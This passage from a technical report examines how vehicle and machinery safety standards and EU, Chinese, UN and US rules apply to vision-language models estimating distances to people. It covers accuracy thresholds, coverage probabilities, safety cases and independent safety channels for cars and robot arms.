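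The requirement for the car in the example could follow the one for the robot arm, applying the same 25% limit to any pedestrian within 20.7 metres. The document has clauses on managing uncertainty, limiting output insufficiencies and choosing metrics and thresholds, but the carmaker has to supply the numbers.

Abbaspour and colleagues work through this process for the software that decides whether a car is on a suitable road. They start with the requirement that the car use diverse sensing to check its location, and end with nine detailed requirements. One of these requires at least 99% of classifications to be correct and allows no more than one false classification in ten hours.

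Another requirement is that the software compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If it also classifies the road at that rate, it gives 180,000 answers in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 of those to be false, while the stricter limit allows only one. Even the stricter limit is not enough by itself to meet the paper's example target of one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, a vehicle covers 1,000 kilometres in ten hours, so other safeguards would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 false answers from leading to an undesired event.

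The paper presents its numbers as a proof of concept and does not test a real system against them. They still give carmakers a reason to be wary of accuracy requirements expressed as percentages.

In the example, the car must also request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if confidence falls below 0.80. This helps only if confidence is low when the answer is wrong, so a carmaker could not simply apply the threshold to a VLM's stated confidence.

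#### Data and evidence

Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers write requirements for a dataset, design and build it, verify and validate it, and maintain it, much as they would a vehicle component. They also carry out a safety analysis to find gaps in the dataset that could make the model unsafe. Abbaspour and colleagues stress that each safety requirement on the AI needs to be linked in both directions to the matching requirements on the data.

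For the distance to pedestrians, the data would need to include children, crouching adults, wheelchair users and partly hidden people. The images would need to come from the camera the car will use, and the distances from a reliable measuring instrument. If engineers later found that the model overestimated the distance to children, they could check whether the data included enough of them.

A carmaker that buys a pretrained model can do this for its own test data and any further training, but usually not for the images and text that the supplier used, where the model may have learned to assume an adult height. Good results on a large independent test set could partly make up for this gap, but the carmaker would have less reason to expect good performance in situations that the test set lacks.

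ISO/PAS 8800 covers the vehicle's interactions with outside AI systems that can affect its safety, such as a model that runs on a supplier's server, but not the development of those systems. It suggests only that their developers may use it as a reference where no other guidance exists for their field. If the supplier changes the model, the carmaker still has to deal with the effect on the car. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the specification requires a modified AI system to be re-approved before it goes back into operation, which would be impossible if the supplier didn't announce the change.

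The evidence supports an assurance argument that the AI system is safe enough for its purpose. In the example, the argument would have to connect the limit of 25% to the car's stopping distance, the test results to that limit, and the test conditions to the streets where the car will drive. ISO/PAS 8800 gives an example structure and calls for regularly re-evaluating the argument while the cars are on the road.

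#### Little detail on particular methods

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building a safety argument specific to each project. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for the document to give detailed requirements for every product. The document deals mainly with machine learning but "does not focus on the details of any specific AI methods", and gives deep neural networks as an example of such a method.

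Its annexes give some more practical help, including an analysis of where ISO 26262 does not fit machine learning, a discussion of what counts as a software unit in a neural network, and a list of common performance metrics. But the document has no procedure for checking whether a VLM's "25.9 metres" came from the image or from a typical distance in its training data, so a carmaker has to design and justify that test itself.

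### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600

ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the automated driving system as a whole. It gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating vehicles at Level 3, where a person must take over when asked, and Level 4, where the system needs no human fallback within its operational design domain. According to ISO, Annex B of the specification applies the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. In the example of the child in the road, ISO/TS 5083 extends the analysis to the rest of the car, including whether another sensor would detect the child and whether the car should have slowed down near a school.

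UL 4600 is an American standard for products that operate without human supervision. The safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, and the third edition dates from 2023. It requires a safety case and lists many topics that the case must consider, but it does not prescribe a technology or set pass marks for tests. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold after release.

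Such an indicator could count how often the VLM's estimate of the distance to a pedestrian exceeds a lidar measurement by more than 25%. If the safety case assumed one such error in 100,000 estimates and the fleet recorded ten in 100,000, the company would have to revise the safety case or change the car, even if nobody had been hurt.

In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of possible indicators to a UN working group. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks the group's documents, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving better than the estimated time to collision did (0.883 versus 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a car that overestimates distances will also record larger gaps than it really keeps, so an indicator based on the VLM's own estimates could look good because those estimates are wrong.

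### The state of revision in December 2026

ISO is revising all three of the main documents. The table separates the published texts from work in progress, as of early December 2026.

| Standard | Published text | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Third-edition drafts on ballot from 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 | Second edition registered as a project |
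| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024 | Marked for revision; ISO 8800-1 and 8800-2 registered on 7 October 2026 |

The ISO 26262 ballot lasts 12 weeks, so it should close on 6 January 2027. It includes the drafts of Part 8, on supporting processes, and Part 10. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026) is a guide to the series and adds no requirements. Both drafts still exclude nominal performance, so the new edition will probably leave the accuracy of distance estimates to SOTIF. They also exempt systems already under development when the new edition appears.

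UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (January 2024) predicted that the third edition would tailor the software requirements in Part 6 to machine learning and would not appear until 2027. The current ballot is consistent with that date, but these drafts do not establish that Part 6 will change in this way. A prediction almost three years old is weak evidence of what the final text will require, and a carmaker cannot claim compliance with that text today.

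A series of full international standards will succeed ISO/PAS 8800. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will contain general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. Part 2 is meant to apply to any AI technology, with later parts adding detail for particular methods such as machine learning. A later part could cover language models, but Parts 1 and 2 are only registered projects, and their scopes do not mention such a part.

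### What the law requires

#### China

China issued GB 44721-2026 on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It is the first mandatory national standard among these rules with a compliance date. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not to automated parking. TechNode reports that it replaces a recommended standard from 2024.

Under the standard, an automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. According to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), authorities will check this by assessing the manufacturer's ability to manage safety and reviewing its safety documentation, and third-party organisations will test the vehicle in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. IGARR's *China* (2026), written before the final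 standard came out, calls the document review an assessment of the safety case.

A confirmatory test of the example car could reveal the 59% error directly if it included a child-sized dummy. If the test used only adult dummies, the manufacturer would have to find the error in its own analysis.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide current to 21 November, lists six drafts of further guidance on AI in vehicles, open for comment from 10 November to 10 December. Two of them concern end-to-end systems, in which a single model turns camera images into driving decisions. The final documents will not be mandatory.

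#### The United Nations

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States and China.

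In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to enter into force within about a month, but Regulation No. 185 has a longer timetable. In a formal notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries until the end of January 2027 to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them do, so it was still a draft in early December 2026.

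The global technical regulation does not bind carmakers by itself. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must notify the forum if it decides it cannot.

Both texts rely on a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after release. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, quotes requirements such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". The firm found that the draft sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements and does not require a particular technology.

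A safety case has an advantage over a fixed test for a hazard such as the child in the road, because it has to address whatever hazards the manufacturer knows about or should have found, while a test can cover only the scenarios its designers thought of. But the outcome depends on the assessor. Someone with little experience of VLMs might accept a low average distance error without asking for results on children.

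In a paper from October 2026 listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposes considering specific requirements for end-to-end driving systems, because it is hard to see how they reach a decision or to reconstruct the cause of an accident. A paper from the United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency explores approving automated driving systems as separate technical units, which could let a supplier obtain approval before a carmaker installs the system. It also warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear, both of which are already problems for a carmaker that buys in a VLM.

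According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, seven parties, including China, the EU and the United States, have proposed a work plan with the final round of draft amendments due by January 2029.

#### The European Union

The EU has a binding rule for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. It covers passenger and goods vehicles in predefined areas or on fixed routes, as well as automated valet parking. A manufacturer must meet performance requirements, pass tests and document that its system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout the system's lifetime. The version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes changes up to 24 March 2026.

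Different rules apply when a human is still driving. Under the UN regulation on driver control assistance, also published on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible even while the system steers and controls the speed. A VLM that supplies distances to such a system must not make the car less safe, but the system is approved on the assumption that the driver is watching the road.

#### The United States

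The United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving systems when Sidley reviewed the law in March 2026. Manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which set requirements and tests. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published 14 rules on 3 June to remove obsolete text from these and related regulations. NHTSA can also grant exemptions, as it did for Zoox's commercial robotaxi, according to AAMVA's *2026 Federal Rules & Regulation* (2026).

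The federal standard closest to the example covers automatic emergency braking. The version NHTSA issued in 2024 would require cars to avoid hitting pedestrian dummies in specified tests, in daylight and darkness, from September 2029. The tests check whether the car stops in time, regardless of how it estimates distance.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a one-year request for comments on 31 July 2026, and the proposed topics include safety cases and verification methods. Until Congress or NHTSA adopts something binding, a company with a poor distance model faces legal pressure mainly after the car is on the road, through recalls like Waymo's and through lawsuits.

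### Language models and distance accuracy

None of the official notices, legal analyses and press reports on these rules mentions language models or a limit on the error of a distance estimate. The UN technical regulation addresses AI in some form, since GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a working paper that clarifies the regulation's statement on the use of AI. The Chinese drafts on AI and end-to-end systems are the current proposals most likely to lead to more specific guidance.

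Some vehicle rules do specify distances. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a system that drives at up to 60 km/h to detect what is at least 46 metres ahead. But a VLM could detect a child at 46 metres, as the rule requires, and report the distance as 73 metres, which is 59% too long.

Regulators also disagree about whether AI needs its own technical requirements. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators check how companies manage AI, including their data, testing and model updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, this would avoid both AI test procedures for individual products and re-approval of each model update. The approach would suit models that change often, but an update can alter every distance estimate and invalidate the measured error margins. The carmaker's own process would have to detect that before the new model was used on the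 road.

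## What do robot and machinery standards require?

Machinery standards come closer than vehicle standards to setting a limit on errors in distance estimates. One technical specification, for sensors that protect people, lists how often the true value must fall within the sensor's reported range. For a typical industrial robot, the range may miss the true value in about one in four million cases, and nobody has shown that a VLM is nearly this reliable. The standards are voluntary, but following them can make it easier to show that a machine complies with EU law, which changes in January 2027.

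### Grading the stop function

One example of a safety function is a robot arm stopping when a hand comes closer than 0.5 metres. ISO 13849, the main standard for the safety functions of machine controls, grades such a function with a performance level (PL) from a to e, where e is the strictest. A designer determines the level from how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they can usually avoid the harm. In this example, the arm could crush a finger, which is a serious injury, and the worker reaches towards the gripper all day. The function therefore needs PL d if the arm is slow enough for the worker to pull away in time, and PL e if it isn't.

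IEC 62061 covers the same functions but uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. In both standards, each level limits the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH or PFHD).

| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
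| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The times assume continuous operation. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to stop the arm, but it injures someone only if a hand comes too close before anyone notices the failure. In a fleet of 1,000 arms running around the clock, with a failure rate at the upper limit for PL d, about nine would fail this way each year.

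Designers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from how long each part of the safety function lasts, whether a second channel can take over, what share of dangerous failures the diagnostics detect, and how well the channels resist a common cause that could disable both. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a paper by Siemens researchers, quotes figures for a conventional emergency stop. The fail-safe processor contributes 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, its input module 1 × 10⁻⁹, its output module 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the emergency-stop button and its wiring about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. The total, excluding the switches that cut the power, is 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, or one dangerous failure in roughly 19,000 years.

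### What the failure rate leaves out

This calculation covers random hardware failures, such as a worn switch or a dead chip. None of its inputs measures how well a model judges distance. A VLM running on a computer as reliable as the one in the Siemens example would still misjudge the distance to a small hand. A "PL d" label on a computer or camera therefore gives no information about the accuracy of the model's distance estimates.

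Software errors belong to a different category, systematic failures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report better known as TR 5469, uses the established definition of a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a certain cause and that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can eliminate. A program with a bug will fail whenever the conditions for the bug arise, so an hourly failure rate, as used for parts that wear out or break, makes little sense for it. The standards instead prescribe how to develop the software, with written requirements, a documented design, reviews, tests and control of later changes. These demands increase with the PL or SIL.

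These development requirements cause the same difficulty for a pretrained VLM as those of ISO 26262. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) adds a maintenance problem. Engineers cannot confine the effects of retraining to one part of a model, so they have to validate the whole system again after each round. Morikawa and Matsubara also believe that current standards effectively rule out a safety requirement that the designers expect the software to violate with some stated probability. A VLM's distance estimates would need that kind of requirement.

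According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

### Two classes of industrial robot

A standard for a specific type of machine, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, takes precedence over general standards such as ISO 13849. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required PL d or SIL 2 for all robots, while the 2025 edition divides robots into two classes.

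| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the moving arm | at most 10 kg | Any robot that exceeds one or more of the Class I limits |
| Maximum force | at most 50 N | |
| Maximum speed | at most 250 mm/s | |
| Required level | PL b or SIL 1 | PL d or SIL 2 |

The arm in the earlier example moves at 1 m/s, so it belongs to Class II. A light, weak arm limited to 0.25 m/s could qualify for Class I, where the permitted rate of dangerous failures is ten times as high.

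These levels apply to the robot itself, under Part 1 of the standard. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including any camera the installer adds. Hartmann and colleagues note that the new edition replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the robot alone does not determine whether working beside it is safe. An installer who connects a VLM to a certified arm therefore can't rely on the arm's certificate to cover the VLM.

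The 2025 edition also requires manufacturers to protect safety-related data. They must provide a way to verify safety settings, such as a checksum that would reveal an accidental change of the stopping distance from 0.5 to 0.05 metres. They must also assess cyber threats and take measures against corrupted or delayed messages, which matter if the model runs on a remote server. These measures can ensure that the program receives the model's answer of "0.6 metres" intact and on time, but they can't ensure that the answer is correct.

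### Standards for protective sensors

#### Vision-based devices

The IEC 61496 series covers the devices that factories already use to detect people, such as light curtains and laser scanners. Part 4-3 covers vision-based protective devices that use stereo cameras. Manufacturers can calculate the error of such a device in advance and then test it. The standard does not cover complex classification of objects or devices mounted on moving machines.

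Part 4-2 allows a different method, in which a camera views a known background pattern and detects a person who blocks part of it. Neither method resembles a VLM that recognises a hand and infers its distance from the usual size of hands. A maker could not get a VLM approved merely by showing that these standards accept cameras.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard for all kinds of protective sensors, describes the guidance in IEC 61496 as clear but limited. That series focuses on particular technologies, typical indoor industrial conditions and detecting adults. The general functional safety standards do not have these limits, but they give sensor makers too little guidance on whether a sensor will detect a person in rain, dust or poor light.

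#### IEC 62998

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2019), the technical specification TS 62998-1, was written to fill this gap. It focuses mainly on systematic capability, the degree of confidence that a design is free enough of systematic faults for its safety integrity level (SIL). It requires a sensor's maker to establish what the sensor can detect and how dependably it does so within stated limits of use.

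The 2026 draft would turn the specification into a full international standard. IEC's members had until 1 May 2026 to vote on it, and publication is planned for September 2027. Until then, the 2019 text remains the published version, and the draft carries a warning against using it for reference. The draft adds requirements on security vulnerabilities and more detailed rules for simulation models. It also applies whenever sensors protect people, whereas the 2019 text applies only where no product-specific standard contains everything necessary.

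Both texts distinguish measurement accuracy, which is the closeness of a measured value to the true value, from measurement uncertainty, which is the spread of values that the measured quantity could reasonably have, given the information used. If a model reports 0.6 metres for a hand that is 0.45 metres away, the 0.15-metre error is a matter of accuracy, while an interval from 0.4 to 0.8 metres would express uncertainty.

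Under the specification, a sensor can output a decision, such as "person in the zone", or a measurement, and either one comes with confidence information. If dirt on the lens makes the measurements less reliable, the sensor can report lower confidence and the machine can slow down. This differs from the confidence a VLM expresses in words, because the sensor's maker has to show that the reported confidence matches actual performance.

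The specification also treats a late answer as dangerous. It defines a "failure to danger" as one that leaves the sensor unable to perform its safety function within the stated response time. If the maker states a response time of 1 second, a correct distance that arrives after 4 seconds is such a failure.

An annex to the guidance lists the body height, chest depth and head size of children, which would help a maker test for an error discussed earlier, in which a model places a child too far away. In public places, a sensor may also have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands.

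#### Minimum coverage

The 2019 specification lists minimum coverage probabilities for six performance classes. Morikawa and Matsubara reproduce these values, shown here with the number of misses each allows.

| Class | Minimum coverage | Misses allowed | Level that fits the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 in about 400 | PL a |
| B | 1 − 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | PL b |
| C | 1 − 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in about 330,000 | PL c |
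| D | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 4 million | PL d or SIL 2 |
| E | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 40 million | PL e or SIL 3 |
| F | 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 400 million | SIL 4 |

Morikawa and Matsubara link class E to SIL 3. The other levels in the last column are inferences from the formula they give:

minimum coverage = 1 − L / D

Here L is the maximum permitted number of dangerous failures per hour, and D is the number of demands per hour, or times the safety function has to act. PL d permits up to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so four demands an hour give 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, exactly the value for class D. Four demands an hour also reproduce the values for classes E and F, while one an hour reproduces those for B and C, and one a day reproduces the value for A.

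Unlike the hardware calculation, the formula applies the hourly limit to wrong measurements. It also shows why the number of demands matters. If the arm hands over a part every 30 seconds and each handover requires the stop function to act, there are 120 demands an hour. The PL d limit would then allow only one miss in 120 million demands.

The 2026 draft has a table with the same title, but its values may differ from the 2019 values, and IEC may still change them before publication.

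### Testing a VLM's answer against these demands

Suppose a company wants to use a VLM as the sensor that stops the Class II arm. Under the approach of IEC 62998, it would have to do roughly the following:

1. *Set the limits of use.* The company could specify adult hands within 2 metres of the gripper, a particular camera and a minimum level of light. This is as feasible for a VLM as for any other sensor.
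2. *Identify the physical properties that affect detection.* For a lidar, these include how strongly skin and clothing reflect light. For a VLM, they include the real size of the hand, the worker's gloves and perhaps how unusual the scene looks. Nobody has a complete list.
3. *Measure the uncertainty.* The company can compare the model's answers with a reference instrument.
4. *Supply confidence information.* It could calculate a bound by conformal prediction, but the model's stated confidence would not be enough.
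5. *Reach the minimum coverage.* For PL d, this presumably means no more than one miss in 4 million.
6. *Answer in time.* The company has to guarantee a response time that includes the slowest answers.
7. *Repeat the work after changes.* A new version of the model would need new measurements.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), Part 3 of the same series, gives further guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms. It lists lidar, radar, ultrasound, stereo cameras and several other sensor types. Its methods for visible light include triangulation, time of flight and depth from focus, which compares images taken at different focal settings. They do not include estimating distance from a single image and learned object sizes. This does not exclude a VLM, since the general approach of Part 1 applies to unlisted technologies, but the company would have little specific guidance.

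Part 3 provides for machine learning by defining training data and including a procedure for algorithms derived from them. Such an algorithm could, for example, classify the objects detected by a lidar, which measures their distances physically.

The coverage requirement is the hardest to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor misses at most once in 4 million cases, the company would need about 12 million independent cases without a miss. At one case per minute, that would take nearly 23 years of continuous testing. A Class I robot presumably needs only class B, which would take 300,000 cases, or about seven months.

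Makers of conventional sensors can often measure the spread of a sensor's errors in a smaller sample and calculate how rare the large errors are. They can do this if the physics of the sensor gives good reason to think that its errors follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, an allowance of about 5 centimetres covers all but one in 4 million overestimates. Morikawa and Matsubara assume a normal distribution in their example of a learned distance measurement.

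For a VLM, the same shortcut gives a misleadingly good result. In *Seeking in Space*, 89% of GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates were within 25% of the truth when the model had all the needed views. If its relative errors followed a normal distribution centred on the truth, their standard deviation would be about 16%, and only one in 4 million estimates would be too high by 79% or more. The arm would have to stop at a reported distance of 0.9 metres instead of 0.5, which many factories could accept.

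But there is no physical reason to expect the errors to follow a normal distribution. A model can identify the wrong object, guess at one it has never seen, or write 1.6 instead of 0.6. With a standard deviation of 16%, a normal distribution gives the last error a probability of less than one in a trillion trillion. People who have worked with language models would expect it far more often. One such mistake in a million estimates would exceed the limit for class D.

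Morikawa and Matsubara are more optimistic about the coverage method. They compare five ways to justify a machine-learning component, including an independent monitor, redundant models and a record of past use. The coverage method gets one of the two best scores for cost and difficulty. They expect it to need little development work but acknowledge a lack of experience with it. The scores are rough judgments rather than test results, and they seem too favourable for a general-purpose VLM that would need millions of test cases. The method is more promising for a small model with a fixed camera and a narrow task.

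On present evidence, a PL d stop function could not rely on a VLM's distance estimate alone. A less demanding level, such as PL a, would allow about one miss in 400, but even that is far stricter than the usual benchmarks.

### AI inside the safety function and around it

TR 5469 distinguishes between using AI to perform a safety function and using conventional safety functions to protect people from equipment that AI controls. In the first case, the VLM detects that a person's hand is too close and stops the robot arm. In the second, the VLM plans the arm's movements, while a laser scanner and a simple safety controller determine when to stop it. TR 5469 also covers AI that engineers use to develop safety functions.

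It divides these uses into levels, shown here with examples for the robot arm.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | The VLM's distance estimate triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | The VLM checks the protective camera's image for dirt |
| B1 | Used only in development, but the resulting function can make automated decisions | AI generates the rules that trigger the stop |
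| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | The VLM sorts test images |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The VLM chooses how close to people the arm works |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of sufficient separation | The VLM describes the scene on a screen |

Level C is easy to overlook. The report's example is an AI technique that changes how often a system's safety function has to act. Suppose a VLM has no safety function of its own, but its errors make a planner underestimate the space the arm needs and bring the arm close to people 40 times an hour instead of 4. By the formula for minimum coverage, the laser scanner's permitted share of misses then falls from one in 4 million to one in 40 million.

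A second scale in the report grades the AI technology. Class I technology can satisfy existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods to close the gaps, and Class III has no known set of methods that would be sufficient. A general-purpose VLM probably belongs in Class III for now, since no established method shows that its distance estimates are dependable. These classes are unrelated to the robot classes in ISO 10218.

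TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs designers but imposes no requirements. Part 1 of the draft TS 22440 series is meant to contain requirements for the same three uses of AI, according to its German project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. These requirements are to be applied alongside existing functional safety standards, so Part 1 would add to ISO 13849 rather than replace it. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* lists Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will consist of examples of application, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A worked example of camera-based distance measurement would be particularly useful, but it is unclear from the title whether Part 3 will include one.

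### Service robots and humanoids

#### Robots among the public

ISO 10218:2025 excludes home robots and service robots that interact with the public. A delivery robot or household helper comes under ISO 13482. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the revision described in ISO's *Robotics* (2024) would extend to service robots in personal and commercial use. The formal enquiry on the draft closed in November 2024, but the new edition had not been published as of April 2026.

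ISO is also drafting a more general document, ISO 25874, on safety requirements common to service and industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics* lists it as a working draft, an early stage. The draft's scope notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. A company can restrict access to a factory to trained adults, but it cannot control who comes near a delivery robot on a pavement. A model that uses adult height to judge distance is therefore much harder to justify there than beside an assembly line.

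#### Why a humanoid cannot simply switch off

When a conventional robot arm loses power, its brakes hold it still. Designers can therefore use a power cut as the final response to almost any problem, including a missing or implausible distance estimate. The standards call an immediate power cut a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, the machine uses its power to come to a controlled halt, then switches off.

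A walking robot needs power to balance. If a safety controller cuts the power mid-step, the robot falls and may hit the person the stop was supposed to protect. Its safe state is to stand still under active control, which requires the motors, computer and balancing software to keep working.

The Siemens researchers examined this problem with a Unitree G1 humanoid moving small objects in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain guarded the open side. If someone crossed it, a fail-safe controller signalled the robot to stop and stand. The researchers could assess the light curtain and the controller with established methods, but not the robot's response, because the robot's computer is not safety-rated and nobody has determined a dangerous failure rate for its balancing software. They therefore do not claim a performance level (PL) for the whole function.

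The robot also had a lidar program that made it stop for obstacles. Although lidar measures distance directly, the researchers left this program out of the safety argument because they had not established its performance level, its diagnostics or its independence from other parts. A VLM's distance estimate would face the same objections, and doubts about its accuracy as well.

Errors in distance estimates also have different effects on a robot that has to balance. An estimate that is too short only makes the fixed arm stop unnecessarily, but a sudden stop can make a humanoid carrying a load down a ramp fall. The required distance may have to increase too, since a robot 1.7 metres tall can strike someone about that far away when it falls over.

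#### ISO 25785-1

Existing standards largely do not cover self-balancing industrial robots. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explains that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot's mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and that ISO 13482 does not apply in industrial environments.

ISO 25785-1 is supposed to close this gap. According to ISO's *Robotics*, it will cover industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Humanoids in homes and shops are outside its scope. As of June 2026, it was a committee draft, so its requirements could still change considerably. A planned second part will cover installing such robots in a workplace.

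A Chinese draft guideline, which was open for comment from 25 August to 23 September 2026, proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, in areas such as capability testing and safety governance (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). Xinhua also reports that reflections and dust can disrupt a robot's perception in factories. Methods for grading a robot's capabilities could eventually include distance estimation, but Xinhua's report doesn't mention any accuracy limit.

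### What EU law adds

#### The Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers have to meet the regulation's essential health and safety requirements before they sell a machine in the EU. If they follow a standard that the EU has formally recognised under the regulation, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers.

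For most machines, manufacturers can assess compliance themselves. The regulation makes an exception for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. An independent organisation, known as a notified body, must assess these even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. When such systems are built into a machine, the notified body must still assess them, but not the rest of the machine.

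It is disputed whether this rule covers a frozen model, whose internal numbers no longer change after training. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that keep learning after they leave the factory. A frozen model does not change its own behaviour, so the manufacturer can test the same version the customer will use.

On the broad reading, a frozen model counts as "self-evolving" because its behaviour evolved during training, and the regulation does not state that learning must continue after the sale. Supporters can also cite the preamble, which gives dependence on data and opacity as reasons for concern, since both apply to a frozen VLM. Although the narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", a frozen model that overestimates the distance to a child will keep making that error, so the broad reading fits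 the risk better.

Where the rule on self-evolving systems applies, a system that works with some autonomy must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The system must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year. For the robot arm, a useful record would include each distance estimate and the resulting decision.

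Under the regulation, a change made after the sale, even one that affects only software, can be a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, so a factory that replaces the arm's frozen VLM with a newer version could become responsible for assessing the modified machine.

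#### The AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, including those on machinery, and the product needs a third-party assessment under those laws. The system's provider must then manage risks and data quality, provide for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The accuracy requirement could require providers to state the error of the distance estimates, although the Act does not set a minimum accuracy.

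The 2024 text applies these obligations to safety components from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Manufacturers need to check the version in force for the date and the treatment of machinery.

The dispute over frozen models affects both laws because the high-risk category depends on third-party assessment. If "self-evolving" excludes frozen models, a manufacturer could sell an arm that relies on a frozen VLM to stop for people, and no notified body would have to be involved. Under the 2024 text, the manufacturer would also not have to meet the high-risk obligations. It would still have to show that the arm is safe.

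## Can the machine be kept safe when the estimate is wrong?

The machine can be kept safe when the estimate is wrong, as long as another sensor can measure the hazard. In the usual design, the VLM proposes a movement, but an independent safety channel has the final decision on speed, distance and force. This channel has its own sensing and logic and can slow or stop the machine by itself. It offers much less protection against hazards that only the model can recognise, such as hot liquid in a cup.

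The approach goes back to the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simpler, safe one when necessary. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same structure for learned controllers. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), the advantage of this structure is that the safety argument depends on the checking gate, so developers can replace the model without repeating the argument. The paper warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems removes this advantage. A new model can also weaken the safety argument if it brings a robot arm close to people more often.

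### One control cycle

Suppose a robot arm is about to hand a part to a worker whose hand is 0.45 metres away, but the VLM's estimate is 0.6 metres. The planner and the safety controller both use the standard speed limit with the settings of Parma and colleagues, but each applies it to its own distance value.

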